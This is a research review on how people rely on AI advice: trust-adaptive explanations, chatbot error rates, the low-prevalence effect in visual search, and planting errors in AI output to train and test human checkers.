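In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an AI that adapts to how much the user trusts it at that moment, because someone who already distrusts an AI hardly needs another reason to doubt it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 problems each. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated and was right 71% of the time in most of the experiments.

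When people disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted whether they accepted its answer. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive AI gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers measured "inappropriate reliance" by adding the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Supporting reasons lowered this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task, and opposing reasons lowered it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The often-quoted figure of 38% is the best result, and it applies only to moments of low trust. Improvements across all disagreements were smaller because the AI behaved normally when trust was from 5 to 8.

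In another experiment, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, helped 60 people with the science questions. The figures cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

| | Ordinary AI | Adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

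Timing seems to matter, because giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and lowered doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. People were randomly assigned to an AI, but their trust then depended partly on how that AI behaved. If supporting reasons restored trust in people who were easily persuaded, the remaining moments of low trust would come from different kinds of people in the two groups. Each group also had only 20 or 30 people. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

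In a separate test of waiting, on the science questions, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking, did not help. The message was untrue, since the AI was doing no extra thinking. A pause therefore helps people who would accept an answer too quickly, but it gives sceptics no reason to change their minds.

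This kind of help would be hard to use outside a laboratory. Participants had to rate their trust after every problem because the researchers could not infer it well from what people did. Their best estimate correlated with the ratings at 0.51, and all their methods were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which chatbot users seldom do. Giving people reasons to doubt an AI they trust highly could do more harm than good if it is much more accurate than they are, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. They did not test whether people judged advice better after the adaptive help ended.

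### Explanations and evidence

An AI's explanation can appeal to people but fail to do what many designers hope it will, which is to help them notice when the AI is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused qualities: whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps people do what they are trying to do.

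*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the last of these with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on whether they were true, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

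| | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts used | d′ | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 36% | 73% | 1.0 | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 39% | 76% | 1.0 | 57% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 32% | 71% | 1.0 | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change which verdicts people used. People found them helpful, but those who had them were less likely to open all the evidence. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse, at least when the evidence was one click away. The experiment cannot show what explanations do when people have no evidence to check. As with the other designs, researchers did not test people after taking the explanations away.

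Putting the evidence on the same page may be more useful than explaining the answer, because it makes checking easier. Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on an AI's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The difference may be partly because participants in this study were fact-checking and had been told to decide whether the AI was reliable. Opening the documents also doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors, since the group without explanations opened the most evidence and still used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

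## Whether training lasts and carries over to AI that is rarely wrong

Most experiments on training used an AI that was wrong much more often than everyday chatbots usually are. The AI was wrong half the time for Shaw and Nave's participants, the Estonian students and many of the Lahore doctors, and about a fifth of the time in some other experiments. High error rates give researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, but training that helps under those conditions may not be worth the effort when errors are rare.

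### How often current AI is wrong

An error rate of a fifth was realistic until recently. When OpenAI tested models on ChatGPT traffic, 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, the model behind several of these experiments, contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. In a later, different test, GPT-5.2 made a major error in 5.8% of responses, according to the website Aigazine, but only 0.8% of its claims were wrong. The rate per response is higher because a response can contain several claims. If it contains seven, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 5.5%.

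Error rates also depend on the task and the chatbot. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a study of seven chatbots in October 2026, reported by the American broadcaster NPR. Of their answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude was wrong on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a test in which major models failed 57% of financial questions.

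On routine office work, errors can be much rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports how a current commercial model did on tasks being designed to test people's skill with AI. The model did a multi-step calculation correctly in all five attempts, detected a conflict between two figures in all ten, and corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. But on other tasks it left in a fault that a careful person would have removed, and on some of these it did so every time. Ten flawless attempts are also compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 flawless attempts to be confident that the rate is below 1%.

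### When checking everything stops paying

Suppose a missed error wastes 100 minutes, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes 2 minutes. A check then saves an average of 40 minutes if half of the answers are wrong and 16 minutes if a fifth are. If only 1% are wrong, it saves 0.8 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes. Checking saves time overall only when more than 2.5% of answers are wrong.

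Checking can still be worthwhile when only 1% of answers are wrong, if most of the errors are in answers of a recognisable kind, as in the earlier example of court citations. If 1,000 answers contain 10 errors, and 8 of those are among 100 answers of that kind, the error rate in that group is 8%.

| Answers checked | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | −1,200 |
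| 100 at random | 200 | 80 | −120 |
| The 100 riskiest | 200 | 640 | +440 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training people to use a reliable AI therefore has to teach them which answers to check. The consequences of an error matter as much as its likelihood. If a missed error loses someone 1,000 minutes, a check saves 8 minutes on average even when only 1% of answers are wrong, so checking every answer is worthwhile again.

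Practice with an AI that is wrong half the time could teach people to check everything, because it makes errors look more common than they are in ordinary use.

People can't easily correct that impression from their own experience. Someone who has thoroughly checked 50 answers and found no errors still can't rule out an error rate of almost 6%, well above the break-even point. They would need about 119 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure the rate was below 2.5%.

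### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who keep checking may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this "low-prevalence effect" in visual search, where people look for a target such as a tumour on a scan or a knife in a suitcase. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

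Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering that there was no target (an effect size of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other things, measured as d′, did not reliably change. The larger studies found smaller shifts, so 1.80 is probably too high, but the direction of the shift is very consistent.

If the same happens with AI output, over-reliance will rise as AI improves, even among people who can judge answers as well as before. Each check will also be less useful, because it will be less likely to catch an error.

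Part of this shift is sensible, because people should want stronger evidence before they call something an error if errors are rare. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold:

β* = (share of content that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (V₁ + C₁) ÷ (V₂ + C₂)

V₁ is the value of leaving right content alone, C₁ is the harm of changing it, V₂ is the value of catching an error, and C₂ is the harm of missing one. A threshold of 5 means that people should object only to something they would be at least five times as likely to see in wrong content as in right content. If V₁ + C₁ equals V₂ + C₂, the threshold is 1 when half of the content is wrong and 99 when 1% is. At 1%, it returns to 1 if errors matter 99 times as much as needless changes. So a lawyer who grows less suspicious of a reliable chatbot is making a mistake only if their suspicion falls further than the stakes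 justify.

Feedback after every case makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because, when targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Jones and colleagues similarly found that feedback on a run of right answers from a chatbot made students more likely to accept the next wrong answer.

Inattention may also contribute to people missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of cases, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, breaks might help as much as training. Rewards can help too, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

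These results may not apply well to chatbots, because reading an argument is unlike scanning an image and few of the experiments used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, students were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 right ones than after five.

### Planting errors in daily work

Airports have tried to solve this problem by making threats seem more common. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it, hoping to make screeners more diligent. Many countries now require it.

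*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at one European airport that projects a threat into the images of about 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the same image again without it. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many projected threats.

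The records from this airport cover 728 screeners and 1.2 million projected threats over four years. The share that screeners detected rose, but every screener worked with the system, so there was no comparison group. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the pictures, since each library held only about 1,000 pictures and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

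Scores on projected threats reflect a real skill. In 1,184 covert tests, screeners caught 79% of the prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. The odds of catching an item were 48% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projected threats. This supports using projected threats to measure skill, but does not show that they improve it.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on that question. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones. Some blocks contained extra cases, called probes, that always had a target and came with feedback. In one experiment, 32 students detected 68.0% of the ordinary targets without probes and 75.6% with them.

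In another of their experiments, students looked for both a T and an O. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in probes, while looking at about as many items as before. Planted errors may therefore direct people's attention more than they increase effort.

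Becker and colleagues think the probes improved discrimination, because detection rose without an increase in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that a change in bias would have been hard to see. If the false-alarm rate started at 1%, a change in bias large enough to explain the rise in detection would have raised it only to about 1.8%.

Other experiments did find more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect. Only bursts of cases with frequent targets and feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used simple images meant to resemble mammograms to compare one observer who saw many planted targets with the usual practice of having two people read each image. Planting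 targets raised both detection and false alarms, with no convincing gain in discrimination, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They tested only 14 initial observers, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

Planted threats can also look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay in plain view on a purse. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

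Employers could plant errors in AI output in much the same way, but there are important differences:

- **Missed errors can do harm.** If a screener misses a projected gun, no gun reaches the aircraft. If an office worker misses a planted error, it may end up in a contract, so the system has to reveal and remove it before anyone uses the text.
- **AI makes many kinds of error.** The results with letters suggest that planting one kind may not help people notice the others. Peh and colleagues insert unsupported additions and omissions, both common in machine-written summaries. They do it with code, because the model refused all five times they instructed it to state a falsehood.
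- **False alarms are harder to resolve.** Airport staff can open a bag, but finding out whether a suspicious sentence is right may take an hour's research.
- **Scores take a long time to become reliable.** Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener for a rough measure of skill, and about 214 on average for one reliable enough to have consequences for an individual. A worker who uses 20 AI answers a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take about eight months to reach 100.

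Planted errors also don't change whether checking is worthwhile. If 1% of answers are wrong and an employer plants errors in another 3%, about three quarters of the errors people find will be planted. People may check more, but checking still prevents only the real errors. With the 2-minute check described above, checking every answer saves time only if a missed real error wastes more than 250 minutes. Planting errors therefore suits tasks like checking drug doses better than tasks like drafting routine emails.

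### Weeks and months later

There is little evidence on how long training lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested French pupils two days after their workshop, and Sauer and colleagues tested people a week after training on a simulation. The class in Barcelona had a five-week follow-up, but only by questionnaire. None of these studies shows whether people still catch an AI's errors several months later.

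Search experiments give some reason to doubt that training lasts. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a short period of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen cases. But that effect is a temporary change in expectations, and knowledge of where an AI fails may last longer. Airports largely avoid the problem by running their system continuously. It works more like a constant prompt than a course, so its four years of records don't show what screeners would remember without it.

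### What a fair test of training needs

The trial proposed earlier for doctors, which randomises training and includes both right and wrong AI answers, is a good starting point for testing whether training works in ordinary use. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements among the right answers, so that people cannot score well just by being suspicious. They also leave speed out of the score, because people who pass on an AI's answer without reading it always finish first.

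Researchers should record what people accept, check and change rather than rely on questionnaires. A review by Lintner, which Peh and colleagues cite, found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which tested performance.

The quality of the finished work can also be misleading, because the AI may have done all of it. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of someone who just copies the AI's output, or uses some equally effortless trick, the "AI floor". If people who lack the necessary skill resort to copying, then

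chance of passing a task = c + (1 − c) × F

where c is the floor and F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task. For people with an even chance of doing that part, a test needs (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as many tasks as one with no floor to be equally precise. That is three times as many at a floor of 50%, and 199 times as many at 99%. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, final accuracy therefore reveals almost nothing about the user.

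Peh and colleagues deal with this by screening out tasks that the AI can pass alone. They also turn the AI off after people hand in their work, then ask them questions about it. In research they cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code. These questions test understanding of one piece of work, so researchers who want to know whether people have kept a skill should also give them a new task without AI.

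The method is promising but unproven. Its creators work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and they have tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates. Of the 155 simulated candidates that simply copied the AI's work, one reached the passing standard.

The test should include kinds of task and error that the training did not cover, and researchers should repeat it after several months. By then the AI will probably have changed. If researchers use the new model, they can't tell whether people have forgotten the training or the model is making different errors. Saved answers from the old model avoid this problem and show everyone the same errors, but people can't ask them follow-up questions. Researchers could use saved answers to measure what people remember and a current model to find out whether the training still helps.

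### How many people a test needs

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, people who each do 100 tasks will see one wrong answer on average, and 37% of them will see none. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 45% takes about 170 independent decisions about wrong answers in each group, as calculated earlier for a trial with doctors. The table assumes that everyone does 100 tasks and sees exactly the stated share of wrong answers, and that decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2.

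| Error rate | Wrong answers per person | People per group | Tasks in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 37 | 7,400 |
| 20% | 20 | 41 | 8,200 |
| 5% | 5 | 62 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 1 | 170 | 34,000 |

When each person does 100 tasks, lowering the AI's error rate from 50% to 20% requires only four more people per group, because going from 20 to 50 decisions per person on tasks where the AI is wrong adds little information. Researchers who can give people that many tasks therefore have little statistical reason to make the AI wrong half the time, and even a 5% error rate is feasible. But many experiments use only six to 20 tasks, and then the number of people needed rises quickly as the error rate falls.

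A smaller study would give each person 30 right answers from the AI and then one wrong one, much as the life-support experiments did. It would still need 170 people per group, but fewer than 11,000 tasks in total. Different people should see different errors, so that the result does not depend on how easy one particular error is to spot.

When AI is rarely wrong, a small rise in under-reliance can outweigh a much larger drop in over-reliance. If 1% of answers are wrong, lowering over-reliance from 60% to 45% prevents 0.15 mistaken acceptances per 100 answers. If the same training raises under-reliance by one percentage point, people reject 0.99 more right answers per 100. The training then reduces total harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 6.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.
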